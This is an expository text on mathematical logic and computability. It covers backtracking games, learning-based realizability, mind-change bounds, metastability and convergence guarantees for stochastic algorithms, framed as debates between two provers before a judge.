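If Alice can prove that a question is limit-computable, Arai's theorem turns her proof into a counter. It concerns IΣₙ, a version of arithmetic that allows proof by induction only for statements with at most n alternating quantifiers, starting with "there is". A question is provably Δ2 in IΣₙ if the theory proves that a Σ2 formulation of it is equivalent to a Π2 one. Arai proved that, for n ≥ 1, this happens exactly when the theory can prove that the question is at some level below an ordinal that depends on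 n:

| Theory | Provable levels |
|---|---|
| Elementary arithmetic | finite |
| IΣ₁ | below ω^ω |
| IΣ₂ | below ω^(ω^ω) |

Each increase of n by one adds another ω to the tower of exponents. Elementary arithmetic, in the first row, is a weaker theory in which induction covers only statements that a program can check directly. Peano arithmetic, the usual theory of the whole numbers, allows induction for all arithmetical statements. Each of its proofs uses only finitely many axioms, so it can be carried out in some IΣₙ. A proof of convergence in Peano arithmetic therefore also gives a counter that starts below the ordinal ε₀, the limit of these towers.

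The harder half of Arai's proof shows how to extract the counter. It starts from a proof that, for every input, at least one of the two answers has a witness, meaning a number that makes its "there is" statement true. Arai expands this proof into an infinite tree in which each step has an ordinal smaller than the one below it. A program then climbs the tree looking for a witness. It tests each candidate against 0, 1, 2, … and, if a check fails, moves further up the tree, where the ordinals are smaller. The guess changes at most twice while the program tests a candidate, so Arai multiplies the ordinals by three to leave room for these changes. Since the ordinals can't go down forever, the program eventually reaches a candidate that passes every check.

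Debaters can use this to support a claim that the guess will settle. Alice can present her proof, the judge can check it line by line, and a program can extract the guess function and the counter from it. The judge can then check at every reversal that the counter, written in a notation fixed in advance, has decreased. But the counter limits only the changes, not the time between them, so it can stay at ω + 4 for a million steps before the next change.

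## Debates in which a claim may be withdrawn

In the stage-naming game, Alice has one chance to name a stage after which the guess stays on her side, and no program can always find such a stage. The game becomes much easier for her if she may withdraw a stage that Bob has refuted and name another. Logicians have studied games that allow such withdrawals since the early 1990s as a way to turn proofs about infinite objects into programs.

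### Learning from the opponent's replies

Alice and Bob play the roles that logicians call Eloise (the defender) and Abelard (the attacker) in games about statements of arithmetic. As before, Alice names a number for each "there is" and Bob for each "for all". Alice also picks a side for each "or", and Bob for each "and". If the statement is true, Alice has a winning strategy, but often no program can follow it.

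Thierry Coquand changed the rules so that Alice can go back and change an earlier choice, using what she has learned from Bob's replies. According to Aschieri's *Interactive Learning Based Realizability and 1-Backtracking Games* (2011), Coquand showed that Alice then has a computable winning strategy for every statement provable in Peano arithmetic.

In a debate over the statement that every program either runs forever or halts, Bob picks a program p and Alice has to pick a side. If she cannot withdraw a claim, she has no computable winning strategy, because one would solve the halting problem. If she can, she starts by claiming that p runs forever, and Bob has to name a step by which p has halted. If p has not halted by that step, Alice wins. If it has, she withdraws her claim, switches to "p halts", and gives Bob's number as the evidence. This is the halting policy with its single mind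 change, except that Bob searches for the halting step.

A function f on the natural numbers, with natural numbers as values, always has a least value:

∃x ∀y f(x) ≤ f(y).

*Two Remarks about Game Semantics of Classical Logic* (Coquand, 2026) uses this statement as the standard example. Alice names 0. Bob names some y, and if f(y) is at least f(0), Alice wins. Otherwise she withdraws 0 and names y, and they continue from there. Each withdrawal lowers the value of f at her number by at least 1, and that value can't fall below 0, so if f(0) = 7, she needs at most seven withdrawals.

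Aschieri compares this with an earlier strategy of Susumu Hayashi's, in which Alice tries the natural numbers in order. That strategy also wins, but f(0) doesn't limit the number of withdrawals. Suppose f is 1 below a million and 0 at a million, and Bob always replies with a million. Alice withdraws a million times under Hayashi's strategy, but only once if she moves to the number Bob has shown her.

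Alice can win this game without finding the least value, because Bob may reply badly. If he answers 0 with a point where f is 9, Alice wins, even if f is 2 somewhere else.

### One level of withdrawal

Berardi, Coquand and Hayashi (2010), in *Games with 1-backtracking*, studied a restricted form of withdrawal. They associate with each game G a second game, bck(G). Berardi and Yamagata, in *A sequent calculus for Limit Computable Mathematics*, give the rules for the version in which only Alice may withdraw:

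- On her turn, Alice may return to any of her earlier choices on the current line of play and choose again.
- This erases all the moves that followed the old choice, and she can't restore them later.
- If the play never ends, Alice loses.

Berardi, Coquand and Hayashi proved that a player has a winning strategy in G that is computable with a halting oracle exactly when the player has a computable winning strategy in bck(G), where the player may withdraw moves. By the limit lemma, a strategy computable with a halting oracle is one whose moves a program can guess and eventually get right, so a player who can withdraw wrong guesses doesn't need the oracle.

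Aschieri later explained the idea behind one half of the proof. Suppose Alice has a computable winning strategy for the game with withdrawal and wants to play the ordinary game using a halting oracle. She imagines a play with withdrawals alongside the real one. Before each choice, she asks the oracle whether any sequence of replies could bring her strategy back to this choice. If so, she finds such a sequence, moves the imagined play to that later point, and asks again. The oracle must eventually answer "no", because an endless play is a loss and her strategy never loses. She then makes the move her strategy gives, which it will never withdraw. She can't lose the real game, because her strategy would then have to withdraw one of these moves.

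The converse has a short proof when every line of G is finite. Suppose a program can guess Alice's winning moves in the limit. Alice plays the program's current guesses. If she reaches a losing end, she computes later guesses until one of them differs from a move she has made, then withdraws the earliest such move. A difference must appear, because she would have won if all her moves had matched the final guesses. The guess for her first move changes only finitely often, so she eventually stops withdrawing that move. Bob's reply to it then stands, and the same reasoning applies to her second move, and so on to the end of the line.

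The theorem connects these games with limit-computable mathematics. *A Limiting First Order Realizability Interpretation* (Nakata and Hayashi, 2001) defines this as the part of ordinary mathematics in which every proof that something exists comes with a function that computes it in the limit. *Mathematics Based on Learning* (Hayashi, 2002) accordingly reads "A or B" as "we can identify A or B in the limit". Berardi and Yamagata describe the original purpose as running a proof on simple examples, like a toy program, to find mistakes in a formal specification. *Mathematics based on incremental learning* calls this "proof animation".

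Berardi and Yamagata also found a proof system whose proofs match Alice's computable winning strategies one for one. Each line of a proof is an ordered list of claims, and returning to a claim deletes everything after it. The system lacks ordinary logic's rule for reordering the list, which would let a proof save the later claims from deletion.

### Programs that learn from refutations

Federico Aschieri and Stefano Berardi described such strategies as programs that keep a finite stock of facts. For example, the program assumes that p runs forever until the stock contains a step at which p halts. It bases its choices on such assumptions. If they cause the game to end in a false claim, the program works out a new fact from the failure, adds it to the stock and tries again. The program is a learning-based realizer of a statement if, for any stock, the final claim is true whenever the program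 has no new fact to add.

Two theorems relate realizers to withdrawal, for statements written without "not" and "implies":

- **Soundness:** every realizer gives Alice a computable winning strategy in the game with one level of withdrawal.
- **Completeness:** if Alice has a computable winning strategy in that game, the statement has a realizer.

Aschieri's paper on 1-backtracking left completeness as a conjecture, which Aschieri (2011) proved in a doctoral thesis, *Learning, Realizability and Games in Classical Arithmetic*. The proof turns the oracle argument into a learning process. The program assumes that its strategy will never return to a choice and, if the strategy does return, records this as a new fact.

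Completeness requires realizers that can search without a limit set in advance. It fails for realizers based on Gödel's system T, a programming language in which every program halts. Some programs halt on every input but compute functions that no program in T can compute. The statement that such a program halts on every input has no realizer based on T, although Alice can win the game by trying running times one after another.

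Realizers can turn provisional claims into results that a judge can check. Suppose we want a number u with f(u) ≤ f(u+1). If f has a least value, any point where f takes that value will do. In Coquand's example, f(0) = 10, f(1) = 8, f(2) = 3 and f(3) = 27. Alice names 0 as the point with the least value, and Bob refutes her with 1. She moves to 1, and he refutes her with 2. She moves to 2, where f(2) ≤ f(3), so u = 2 and the debate ends. If f(4) = 0, Alice's last claim about the least value was false, but the judge can still confirm that u = 2 is correct. More generally, if a realizer based on T shows that every x has a y passing some check, Aschieri can extract a program in T that computes such a y.

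### Returning to a withdrawn claim

One level of withdrawal is not enough for all of classical arithmetic. For example, it is not enough for the statement that every program raises either finitely many alarms or infinitely many. If Alice had a computable winning strategy for this statement with one level of withdrawal, she could also win the ordinary game with a halting oracle. Her choice of side would then decide whether a given program raises finitely many alarms, which is a Σ2 question that no guess function can settle.

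In Coquand's unrestricted game, Alice may also return to claims that she has withdrawn. This lets her win, as we can see with the program that raises alarms only at steps 3, 40 and 1000:

1. Alice claims that there are infinitely many alarms, and Bob challenges her to show one after step 500.
2. She withdraws this and claims that there are no alarms after step 500. Bob points to the alarm at step 1000.
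3. She returns to her original claim and answers Bob's challenge with step 1000.

Alice wins by defending "infinitely many", although the program raises only three alarms. The whole statement is true, but the judge can't tell from her win which half is true. Bob could have forced her to switch to the true half by naming a step after the last alarm, but no program can find such a step in general. In the halting example, by contrast, Bob can refute a false "runs forever" by running the program.

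### Withdrawals and mind changes

Suppose Alice defends the claim that the number of alarms is odd. She names step 3, and Bob replies with step 40, when the count is two. Alice withdraws 3, runs the program until the count is odd again, and names step 1000. Bob cannot refute this, so being allowed one withdrawal lets Alice defend her claim with a simple search.

A bound on mind changes gives a bound on withdrawals, which follows directly from the definitions. Let g be a guess function that changes at most k times on input x, and suppose the true answer is yes. Alice names the first stage at which the guess is yes. Whenever Bob replies with a stage at which it is no, she withdraws and names the next stage at which it is yes. Her searches always end because the guess settles on yes. If she withdraws w times, her stages s and Bob's refutations t alternate:

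s₀ < t₁ < s₁ < t₂ < s₂ < … < t_w < s_w.

The guess is "yes" at every s and "no" at every t, so it changes at least once between each stage and the next, which makes at least 2w changes in total. Therefore 2w ≤ k, and Alice makes at most k/2 withdrawals, rounded down. If the guess starts at "no", it also has to change before s₀, which lowers the limit to (k − 1)/2, rounded down. With at most three alarms, both limits equal one withdrawal.

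A dishonest Alice could ignore this limit. If the program raised alarms only at steps 3 and 40, she could name 41, then 42, then 43, and make Bob refute her each time. The judge can prevent this by accepting a new stage only if it comes after Bob's last refutation and the guess there is yes. The proof then holds whether or not Alice is honest. But when no such stage remains, she can still say she is looking for one.

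Under the original rules, withdrawal also gives both sides computable honest strategies for some questions that no guess function can settle. Suppose Alice claims that a program raises only finitely many alarms. She names a step after which she expects none, and whenever Bob finds a later alarm, she moves to that step. If the alarms stop, she withdraws only finitely many times. If they never stop, Bob can always find another, so the debate never ends and she loses under the rule about endless play. The same method works for every Σ2 question, with Alice trying 0, 1, 2, … in turn. But the judge would have to watch forever to apply the rule about endless play. A standing verdict doesn't help either, because if the alarms never stop, Bob can refute Alice's current claim and she can replace it infinitely often.

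### Opponents who never finish

Aschieri's soundness theorem guarantees that Alice wins after finitely many moves if Bob always makes his next move. But a program playing Bob may search for a reply forever, even when Alice needs at most one withdrawal. For example, given any program p, let f(n) be 1 if p is still running after n steps and 0 if it has halted. Alice claims that f is smallest at 0. If f(0) = 1, Bob can refute her only by finding a step by which p has halted. As before, no judge program can always determine whether Bob will eventually reply, and any computable deadline would sometimes expire before he found an existing refutation.

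Debates can also go on forever if both players may withdraw claims. Coquand presents a theorem of Berardi's that exactly one player is to blame for any such debate. Tracing each move back to the earlier move it answers reveals a single infinite chain of moves, all by the same player, that accounts for the whole debate. A judge can't use this to end the debate, because finding the chain requires the complete, infinite record.

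If Alice has more computing power than Bob, unlimited withdrawals can let her win with a false claim. Coquand describes an example of Sergei Soloviev's that uses the Ackermann function f, which grows faster than any primitive recursive function. A primitive recursive function is roughly one that a program can compute using only loops whose lengths it fixes before they start. Suppose Alice claims that some value f(x) is at least as large as every natural number. Bob could refute any x by naming f(x) + 1, but if his strategy must be primitive recursive, his replies can't always exceed f(x). Alice can try x = 0, 1, 2, … until his reply is no larger than f(x), and she wins without needing to know in advance which x will work.

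In an example of Berardi's, Alice can win even when she claims a contradiction, that some function is both 0 everywhere and not 0 somewhere. She plays functions that are 0 on ever longer initial stretches and 1 afterwards, and Bob must point to a place where the current function is not 0. If he always replies after reading finitely many values, he eventually points to a place inside the initial stretch, and Alice wins by showing him a 1 further along. If Bob may withdraw too, he can correct each mistake, but the debate may never end.

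### How long these debates can last

The length of a debate depends on how freely the debaters may withdraw and restore claims. In *Game Semantics and the Geometry of Backtracking*, Aschieri (2015) measures this freedom by a strategy's backtracking level. At level 1, a debater can withdraw a claim but never restore it. At level 2, the debater can also reverse a withdrawal. Higher levels allow reversals of those reversals, and so on.

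Aschieri proved that for two strategies of size at most k, the lower of their two levels determines how fast the bound on the number of moves grows with k. If the lower level is 1, the bound is exponential in k. If it is 2, the bound is doubly exponential, and each further level adds another exponential. Aschieri had expected the higher level to matter. An honest debater who stays at level 1 can therefore keep the bound to a single exponential, however complicated the opponent's withdrawals are. Older bounds depended on the depth of the game, meaning the length of its longest line without withdrawals. For level-2 strategies in a game of depth 1000, they gave a tower of exponentials of height 1001, compared with a height of 3 under Aschieri's theorem. But a bound on the number of moves doesn't limit how long a debater spends on each move.

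*Games with backtracking options corresponding to the ordinal analysis of PA* (Ken, 2024) relates levels of withdrawal to the strength of the arithmetical theories IΣₖ that Arai studied. One player, Delayer, pretends to have a non-empty set of numbers with no least element in a given well-ordering, though no such set can exist. The other, Prover, asks whether particular numbers are in the set. Whenever Delayer answers "yes", Delayer must also name a member earlier in the ordering. Prover wins by forcing a contradiction before a clock runs out.

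The clock in the simplest game is an ordinal that starts at ω^h, for a fixed whole number h, and falls every turn, so every play ends after finitely many turns. Each further game also lets Prover return to an earlier position in the previous game while keeping the answers learned since then. Ken proved that if induction along the ordering has a proof of height h in IΣₖ, Prover can win the kth game with parameter h. If the ordering is long enough, Delayer can win instead. As h grows, the lengths that Ken proved sufficient for Delayer to win approach ω^ω for k = 1 and ω^(ω^ω) for k = 2. The same ordinals limit the mind-change counters in Arai's theorem.

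## Commitments about how fast the guess converges

A judge who has a rate bound knows a stage by which the last mind change will have come, so the judge can wait until then and rule. A limit on the number of mind changes doesn't provide such a stage. Other commitments about convergence give the judge less than a rate bound but are easier to obtain. Mathematicians have studied them mainly for sequences of numbers, such as successive estimates of a probability. A yes-or-no guess is the special case in which every number is 0 or 1.

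### Three ways to say that the alarms stop

We can write a program's alarm log as an endless row of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for every step that has an alarm. Avigad (2016), in *Computability and uniformity in ergodic theory*, gives three ways to say that such a row contains only finitely many 1s:

1. After some position, there are no more 1s.
2. For some number k, the row contains at most k 1s.
3. The row does not contain infinitely many 1s.

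These statements are equivalent in ordinary mathematics, but backing them up takes different information. For the program that raises alarms at steps 3, 40 and 1000, backing up statement 1 requires naming a step, such as 1000. Backing up statement 2 requires a count, such as three, and backing up statement 3 requires neither. Avigad expresses statement 3 as the claim that if a rule f is supposed to name, for every step n, a later step f(n) with an alarm, then the rule fails for some n.

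We can find the failure by applying the rule repeatedly. The best possible rule for this program gives f(0) = 3, f(3) = 40 and f(40) = 1000, but no alarm comes after 1000, so the rule fails there. This search ends for any program whose alarms stop, though we can't say in advance how long it will take.

### Four kinds of information

Each of Avigad's statements has a counterpart for a sequence of numbers x₀, x₁, x₂, … that converges. Kohlenbach and Safarik (2013), in *Fluctuations, effective learnability and metastability in analysis*, add a fourth kind of information, which they call effective learnability. From strongest to weakest, for a tolerance ε > 0:

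- **Rate of convergence:** a function r such that |xᵢ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for all i, j ≥ r(ε).
- **Fluctuation bound:** a function F such that the sequence has at most F(ε) fluctuations. A fluctuation is a pair of stages i < j with |xᵢ − xⱼ| > ε. We count only pairs that don't overlap, although one may start where another ends.
- **Effectively learnable rate:** a pair (B, L), where L is a procedure for correcting guesses at r(ε), starting from 0. If a candidate c is too early, there is a fluctuation at or after c. L takes the first one and returns a new candidate. After at most B(ε) corrections, the candidate is right.
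- **Rate of metastability:** a function Φ such that, for every function h on the natural numbers, some n ≤ Φ(ε, h) satisfies |xᵢ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for all i and j from n to n + h(n).

Terence Tao's term "metastability" means that the sequence stays still for a while, and h sets how long it must do so.

For a yes-or-no guess and a tolerance below 1, a rate of convergence is a bound on the settling stage, and a fluctuation bound is a mind-change bound. For any one input, each bound is a single number that we could write into a program, so the difficulty is computing it for every input. For a sequence of numbers, the tolerances play the role of the inputs, because one program has to find r(ε) for every ε.

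Each kind of information gives us the next by a short argument:

- If r is a rate of convergence, every fluctuation starts before stage r(ε). No two start at the same stage, so there are at most r(ε) of them.
- If F is a fluctuation bound, L can simply move the candidate to the end of the fluctuation that refuted it. Each correction uses up a new fluctuation, so F(ε) corrections are enough.
- If (B, L) is given, we can run the learning procedure but look for fluctuations only between the current candidate c and c + h(c). If there are none, we have found a stable stretch. Otherwise we correct c and try again. After at most B(ε) corrections c is right, so its stretch is stable.

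Kohlenbach and Safarik showed that metastability rates obtained from B and L have a simple form. We start at 0 and repeat two steps B times, jumping to the end of the current stretch and then applying L. They also proved a converse, that a metastability rate of this form for a convergent sequence gives us a suitable B and L. Neri and Powell (2024), in *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes*, considered the case where L does nothing, so we only jump from the end of one stretch to the end of the next. The number of jumps we need is then the same as a fluctuation bound.

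### Specker sequences

None of these implications works in reverse. Ernst Specker showed in 1949 that an increasing, computable sequence between 0 and 1 may have no computable rate of convergence. To build such a sequence, we number all programs 0, 1, 2, … and let sₙ be the sum of 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ over those programs k ≤ n that halt within n steps.

This sequence has an easy fluctuation bound. It only rises and never exceeds 1, so it has fewer than 1/ε separate rises of more than ε. For ε = 1/4, that means at most three.

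With a computable rate r, however, we could solve the halting problem. To find out whether program k halts, we would compute r(1/2ᵏ⁺²) and run the program for that many steps. If it hadn't halted by then, it never would, because its halting would raise the sum by 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, which is twice the tolerance.

Knowing the exact limit would give us a rate, since we could wait until sₙ came within ε of it. Alice could therefore offer the limit as advice. If her number is too low, the sequence eventually passes it, and Bob can point to the stage where that happens. If it is too high but no more than 1, he can never refute it, just as he could never refute an overcount of alarms. Avigad reports a similar result for ergodic averages, which are long-run averages of a measurement on a changing system. For the mean ergodic theorem, knowing the size of the limit is enough to compute a rate. Without it there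 may be no computable rate, although there are at most (25‖x‖/ε)² fluctuations, where ‖x‖ is the size of the starting point. For ‖x‖ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that bound is 62,500.

A judge who doesn't know which sequence is under discussion has a similar problem even when every sequence is easy to compute. *Fluctuation bounds for ergodic averages of amenable groups* (Warren, 2019) gives the example of a family whose nth sequence is n zeros followed by ones forever. Each sequence changes only once, but no single stage is late enough for all of them to have settled.

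### Learnable rates and their limits

A rate can be learnable even when no program can compute a fluctuation bound. Suppose a monitor runs a program p and, if p halts at step t, raises an alarm at every step from t + 1 to 2t. The parity of the alarm count then changes t times. No program can compute a bound on this number from p, because otherwise we could run p for that many steps to find out whether it ever halts. But we can learn a bound on when the alarms stop with only one correction. We first guess step 0, and if the first alarm comes at step a, we change the guess to 2a, since the last alarm comes before that step.

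Kohlenbach and Safarik combined bursts like these into a single sequence that converges to 0. Program k switches the value back and forth between 0 and 1/2ᵏ, and the number of switches depends on how long the program took to halt. For a tolerance of 1/2ᵏ, k + 1 corrections are enough, because only the first few programs can cause a large enough burst and each does so only once. But a computable bound on the number of fluctuations would make the halting problem decidable.

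Metastability is weaker still. Any computable, convergent sequence of fractions has a computable rate of metastability, because for any ε and computable h we can try n = 0, 1, 2, … until we find a stable stretch. But B and L aren't always computable.

This has a short proof for monitors that raise finitely many alarms. Suppose a program could compute a suitable B and L for the alarm parity of every such monitor. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a monitor that computes its own B and L. It computes the current candidate stage, raises an alarm after that stage, and repeats this with each corrected candidate until it has raised B + 1 alarms. These alarms refute the starting candidate and all B corrections, which contradicts the assumption that one of them is right.

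Kohlenbach and Safarik proved the corresponding result for a single sequence of numbers. In their construction, the outcome of one search determines how many further searches can disturb the sequence, so no program can compute a bound on the number of corrections in advance.

The information Alice can offer also depends on how she proves the sequence converges. If her proof is constructive, meaning roughly that it never assumes a statement must be either true or false, we can extract a rate of convergence from it. Kohlenbach and Safarik proved that we can still extract B and L if the proof also assumes "this program halts or runs forever" for a number of programs that the proof itself bounds. Proofs in quite strong systems of ordinary mathematics still give a rate of metastability. Kohlenbach and Safarik found no comparable test for fluctuation bounds, so they have to inspect L after extracting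 it and check that its jumps aren't too long compared with the gaps between fluctuations.

### What the judge can do with each commitment

Suppose Alice makes a commitment about a computable sequence and Bob tries to refute it. The table follows from the definitions, for a fixed tolerance:

| Alice's commitment | What it lets the judge do | How Bob can refute it if it is false | How Alice can confirm it if it is true |
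|---|---|---|---|
| Rate: no fluctuations from stage r on | Give a final verdict at stage r | Show one fluctuation after r | Only by a proof |
| At most F fluctuations | Give a final verdict after the Fth fluctuation | Show F + 1 fluctuations | Only by a proof |
| Learning procedure L with at most B corrections | Set a provisional deadline and move it at most B times | Refute the starting candidate and B corrections | Only by a proof |
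| A stable stretch of length h(n) starting at some n ≤ Φ | Rely on the sequence during that stretch | Show a fluctuation in the stretch for every n ≤ Φ | Name n and let the judge check |

For a sequence of numbers, a final verdict means an estimate that is within ε of the limit.

Bob can refute a false rate, fluctuation bound or learning procedure with a simple search. If the commitment is true, he searches forever, and the judge again can't tell whether he will eventually find a refutation. A halting oracle could confirm the commitment by determining that Bob's search never ends.

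Learning procedures are still useful in practice because they let the judge derive a deadline from an observation. Suppose the judge is watching the monitor that produces a burst of alarms, and the first alarm comes at step 601. If Alice's commitment is correct, the burst ends by step 1202, and the judge can then give a final verdict on the parity. Until an alarm comes, the answer "even" is provisional.

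### Debating a stable stretch

With metastability, a debate can end in a final verdict without Alice having to prove anything. Take an increasing sequence between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 1/4 and the function h(n) = n + 1. If we start at stage 0 and keep jumping to the end of the current stretch, from n to 2n + 1, we get four stretches:

| Stretch | Length |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 |
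| 3 to 7 | 4 |
| 7 to 15 | 8 |

If the sequence rose by more than 1/4 in each of the four stretches, it would rise by more than 1 in total, which is impossible. So it rises by at most 1/4 in at least one stretch, and any two terms in that stretch are within 1/4 of each other. For example, if x₀ = 0, x₁ = 0.3, x₃ = 0.6, x₇ = 0.9 and x₁₅ = 0.95, the stretch from 7 to 15 is stable.

We can turn this into a debate with three moves:

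1. Bob chooses the tolerance and the function h.
2. Alice names a stage n, no later than the bound that the argument above gives.
3. Bob names two stages between n and n + h(n).

The judge computes the two terms and rules for Alice if they differ by at most the tolerance. Alice has a computable winning strategy, which is to check the stretches in order until she finds a stable one. She doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the sequence.

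Bob must choose h before Alice names n. If she had to name n first, he could make the stretch as long as he liked, so she would need a stage after which the sequence never moves by more than 1/4. For a Specker sequence, no program can find such stages for every tolerance.

Bob could choose the length of each stretch only when Alice proposes its starting point, instead of revealing the whole function at once, as long as she can withdraw that point if she finds a rise of more than 1/4. She then moves to the end of the stretch and asks for a new length, which happens at most three times in an increasing sequence between 0 and 1.

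The debate decides whether the guess is stable over some stretch of stages, which does not determine the limit. If a sequence stays at 0 for a million stages and then jumps to 1, Alice can win by naming stage 0, because the sequence does not change between stage 0 and stage 1. The same is true of a yes-or-no guess. With at most three alarms, the guess stays the same throughout at least one of the four stretches. For the program that raises alarms at steps 3, 40 and 1000, the guess is "even" from step 0 to step 1, but the total number of alarms is odd.

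A judge may still want to know about a stretch of stages over which the quantity holds steady. If an action that starts at stage n takes h(n) stages, Alice's answer gives a stage at which the action can start and finish before the quantity changes. This requires computing the sequence ahead of time. If each stage is a day's worth of new data, nobody can check the stretch until it is over.

Small tolerances also require a very large number of stages. With h(n) = n + 1, a tolerance of 1/100 takes a hundred stretches, and the last one ends at stage 2¹⁰⁰ − 1, a 31-digit number.

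### When ordinary debate is enough

A judge with limited time can deal with such late stages if someone can compute the guess in little memory. This gives a simple condition under which ordinary debate settles a limit question. Let g(x,s) be the guess function and N the length of the input x. Suppose that

- on every input of length N, the guess settles by stage 2^q(N), where q is a known polynomial;
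- a program can compute g(x,s) using an amount of memory that is polynomial in N and log s.

The limit question is then in PSPACE, the class of questions that a program can decide with polynomial memory. The guess has settled by stage s = 2^q(N), so the true answer is g(x,s). Counting up to s may take far too long, but we can write s with q(N) + 1 binary digits. The logarithm of s is q(N), so computing the guess at that stage takes memory polynomial in N.

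Irving and colleagues' theorem therefore implies that a polynomial-time judge can settle the question by debate. The debaters argue about the value of g at one fixed stage. Computing that value takes finitely many steps, so the halving game applies. As before, the honest debater may need exponential time.

Every PSPACE question meets both conditions, since the guess function can ignore s and give the right answer from the start. The questions that meet both conditions are therefore exactly those in PSPACE.

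Both conditions are needed. If g could use any amount of memory, a guess function that is right from stage 0 could answer any decidable question. If the guess could take until stage 2^(2^N) to settle, the limit questions would include everything that a program can decide with 2^N bits of memory. The guess at stage s would be the program's output when it has only log s bits of memory, or "no" if it runs out. Some of these questions are outside PSPACE, by the space hierarchy theorem.

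We can prove the bound on the settling stage for monitors with limited memory. Suppose a monitor has m bits of memory, including its current place in the program, and receives no outside input. It has at most 2ᵐ possible states, so within 2ᵐ steps it must return to an earlier state and then repeat the same loop forever. Any alarm in the loop would recur forever, so if there are finitely many alarms, they all come within the first 2ᵐ steps.

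For a monitor with 60 bits of memory, the debaters therefore need to argue only about the parity of the alarms in the first 2⁶⁰ steps. The halving game takes 60 rounds, with one extra bit in each state for the parity. The debaters can also settle whether the number of alarms is finite, by arguing about whether any alarm occurs in the next 2⁶⁰ steps. No guess function can settle that question for programs with unlimited memory. The bound on the settling stage also fails if the monitor receives new data from outside, because it may then return to an earlier state and behave differently.

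### Algorithms that use randomness

Many algorithms, including those that train neural networks, make random choices, so their results differ from run to run. Since 2024, several papers have worked out what we can say about how such processes converge.

Neri and Powell's 2024 paper on stochastic processes gives a bound for supermartingales and submartingales. A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never more than its current value, and in a submartingale it is never less. Suppose the average size of the terms, E|Xₙ|, is always below K. Then for any tolerance ε, probability λ and function h, there is a stage n such that, with probability greater than 1 − λ, all terms from n to n + h(n) are within ε of each other. To find a bound on n, we start at m = 0 and replace m with m + h(m) about c(K/λε)² times, where c is a fixed constant. The bound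 doesn't depend on the probability distribution.

They can't give a computable rate of convergence in general, because a Specker sequence is a submartingale with no randomness in it.

Part of their method uses the average number of fluctuations to find a stretch that probably contains none. Suppose a process has at most 10 fluctuations per run on average. Then among 201 successive stretches, at least one has less than a 5% chance of containing a fluctuation. Otherwise the average would be at least 201 × 0.05 = 10.05. For martingales, they first count how often the process crosses narrow bands of values, then use those counts to bound the number of fluctuations.

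The number of stretches a guarantee must allow for also depends on whether one stretch has to work for nearly all runs or each run may have its own. If a random sequence only rises and stays between 0 and 1, each run can have only a few large rises, so one of its first few stretches is stable. But different runs may rise at different times, and Neri and Powell showed that any guarantee of a common stretch for all such processes must allow for at least 1/(λε) stretches. For ε = 1/4 and λ = 1/20, this is 80, compared with four if each run may have its own.

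Neri and Powell (2025), in *A quantitative Robbins-Siegmund theorem*, extended these results to a theorem that researchers often use to prove that random algorithms converge. Let Xₙ measure the algorithm's error after n steps. The theorem assumes that

E[Xₙ₊₁ | the run so far] ≤ (1 + Aₙ)Xₙ − Pₙ + Cₙ.

Here Pₙ is the progress made at step n, and Aₙ and Cₙ are disturbances. These quantities are nonnegative, and each kind of disturbance has a finite total with probability 1. To get numbers from the theorem, we also need a bound on the average starting error and high-probability bounds on the accumulated disturbances.

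The resulting numbers can be very large. For a supermartingale that is never negative and has an average starting value below 2, Neri and Powell's general theorem gives up to 320,000 jumps for ε = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, using their upper estimate of 200 for the constant. We may then have to look as far as step 320 million if each stretch is 1000 steps long, or step 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ if each stretch is about as long as everything before it.

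Neri and Powell also found a more practical bound on how long an algorithm takes to first reach a good solution. In the simplest case, the step size is constant, the disturbances have known maximum totals, and the algorithm makes progress at least proportional to δ(ε) whenever its error is ε or more. With probability greater than 1 − λ, the error then falls below ε within d/(λδ(ε)) steps, where d is a constant that depends on the starting error, the step size and the disturbances. The bound holds because total progress stays under a limit with high probability, and an algorithm whose error stayed large for too long would exceed that limit. But the error may rise again later, and they have only a metastable guarantee that it stays small, which covers one stretch at a time.

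Neri, Pischke and Powell (2026), in *Generalized fluctuation bounds for stochastic algorithms in the presence of compactness*, deal with problems that may have many solutions. If there is only one solution, or the problem is regular in a suitable sense, it is often possible to find a rate of convergence. Otherwise computable rates don't exist in general, even for algorithms without randomness, and Specker sequences again provide the counterexamples. Neri and colleagues give a rate of metastability instead, under three main assumptions:

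- The expected distance to any given solution, or some increasing function of it, never rises from one step to the next, apart from errors with a finite total.
- The algorithm keeps returning to approximate solutions.
- The approximate solutions lie in a region that we can cover, for any tolerance, with a known finite number of small balls.

Their formula also needs numerical bounds for each of these assumptions and for how far the algorithm is likely to wander, but it doesn't need the probability distribution. With probability greater than 1 − λ, a run has a stable stretch by the stage that the formula gives, but different runs may have different stretches. As an example, they apply the theorem to an algorithm for finding a point that a whole family of maps leaves in place. At each step, the algorithm picks a map at random and moves part of the way towards the point where that map sends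 its current position.

In a debate about a random algorithm, Bob needs repeated, independent runs to refute a commitment, since the commitment allows for some bad runs. Suppose Alice claims that the probability of a fluctuation between steps 1000 and 2000 is below 5%, and Bob shows that 20 of 100 runs had one. If her claim were true, this would happen less than once in a million such tests. Bob can carry out the test because he can stop each run at step 2000. If Alice had instead claimed that the probability of any fluctuation after step 1000 was below 5%, a run with no fluctuation so far would remain undecided, however long he let it continue.

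## Ruling at a deadline, or by proof

A judge who has no commitment about convergence can still set a deadline and rule according to the guess at that point. Let d be a program that reads an input x and returns a stage d(x). The judge waits until stage d(x) and announces g(x, d(x)) as the final verdict.

### Every computable deadline fails infinitely often

If the question is undecidable, this verdict is wrong on infinitely many inputs, whichever program d the judge uses. As we saw with rules for when to stop waiting, if there were only finitely many errors, a program could store and correct them, and it would then decide the question. The argument only requires that such a program exists, so nobody has to know which inputs it stores.

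The inputs on which the judge errs also form an undecidable set. If a program could determine, for every input, whether the verdict was wrong, we could reverse the wrong verdicts and again decide the question.

For any finite collection of inputs, however, a fixed deadline gives the right ruling on every one if it is set at the latest stage at which any of them settles, but finding that stage is difficult.

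### The busy beaver problem

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has a tape of cells that each hold 0 or 1, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. In 1962 Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the most steps an n-state machine can take before halting when it starts on a tape of 0s. An n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will never halt, so a program that computed S(n) for every n could decide which such machines halt, and no program can do that.

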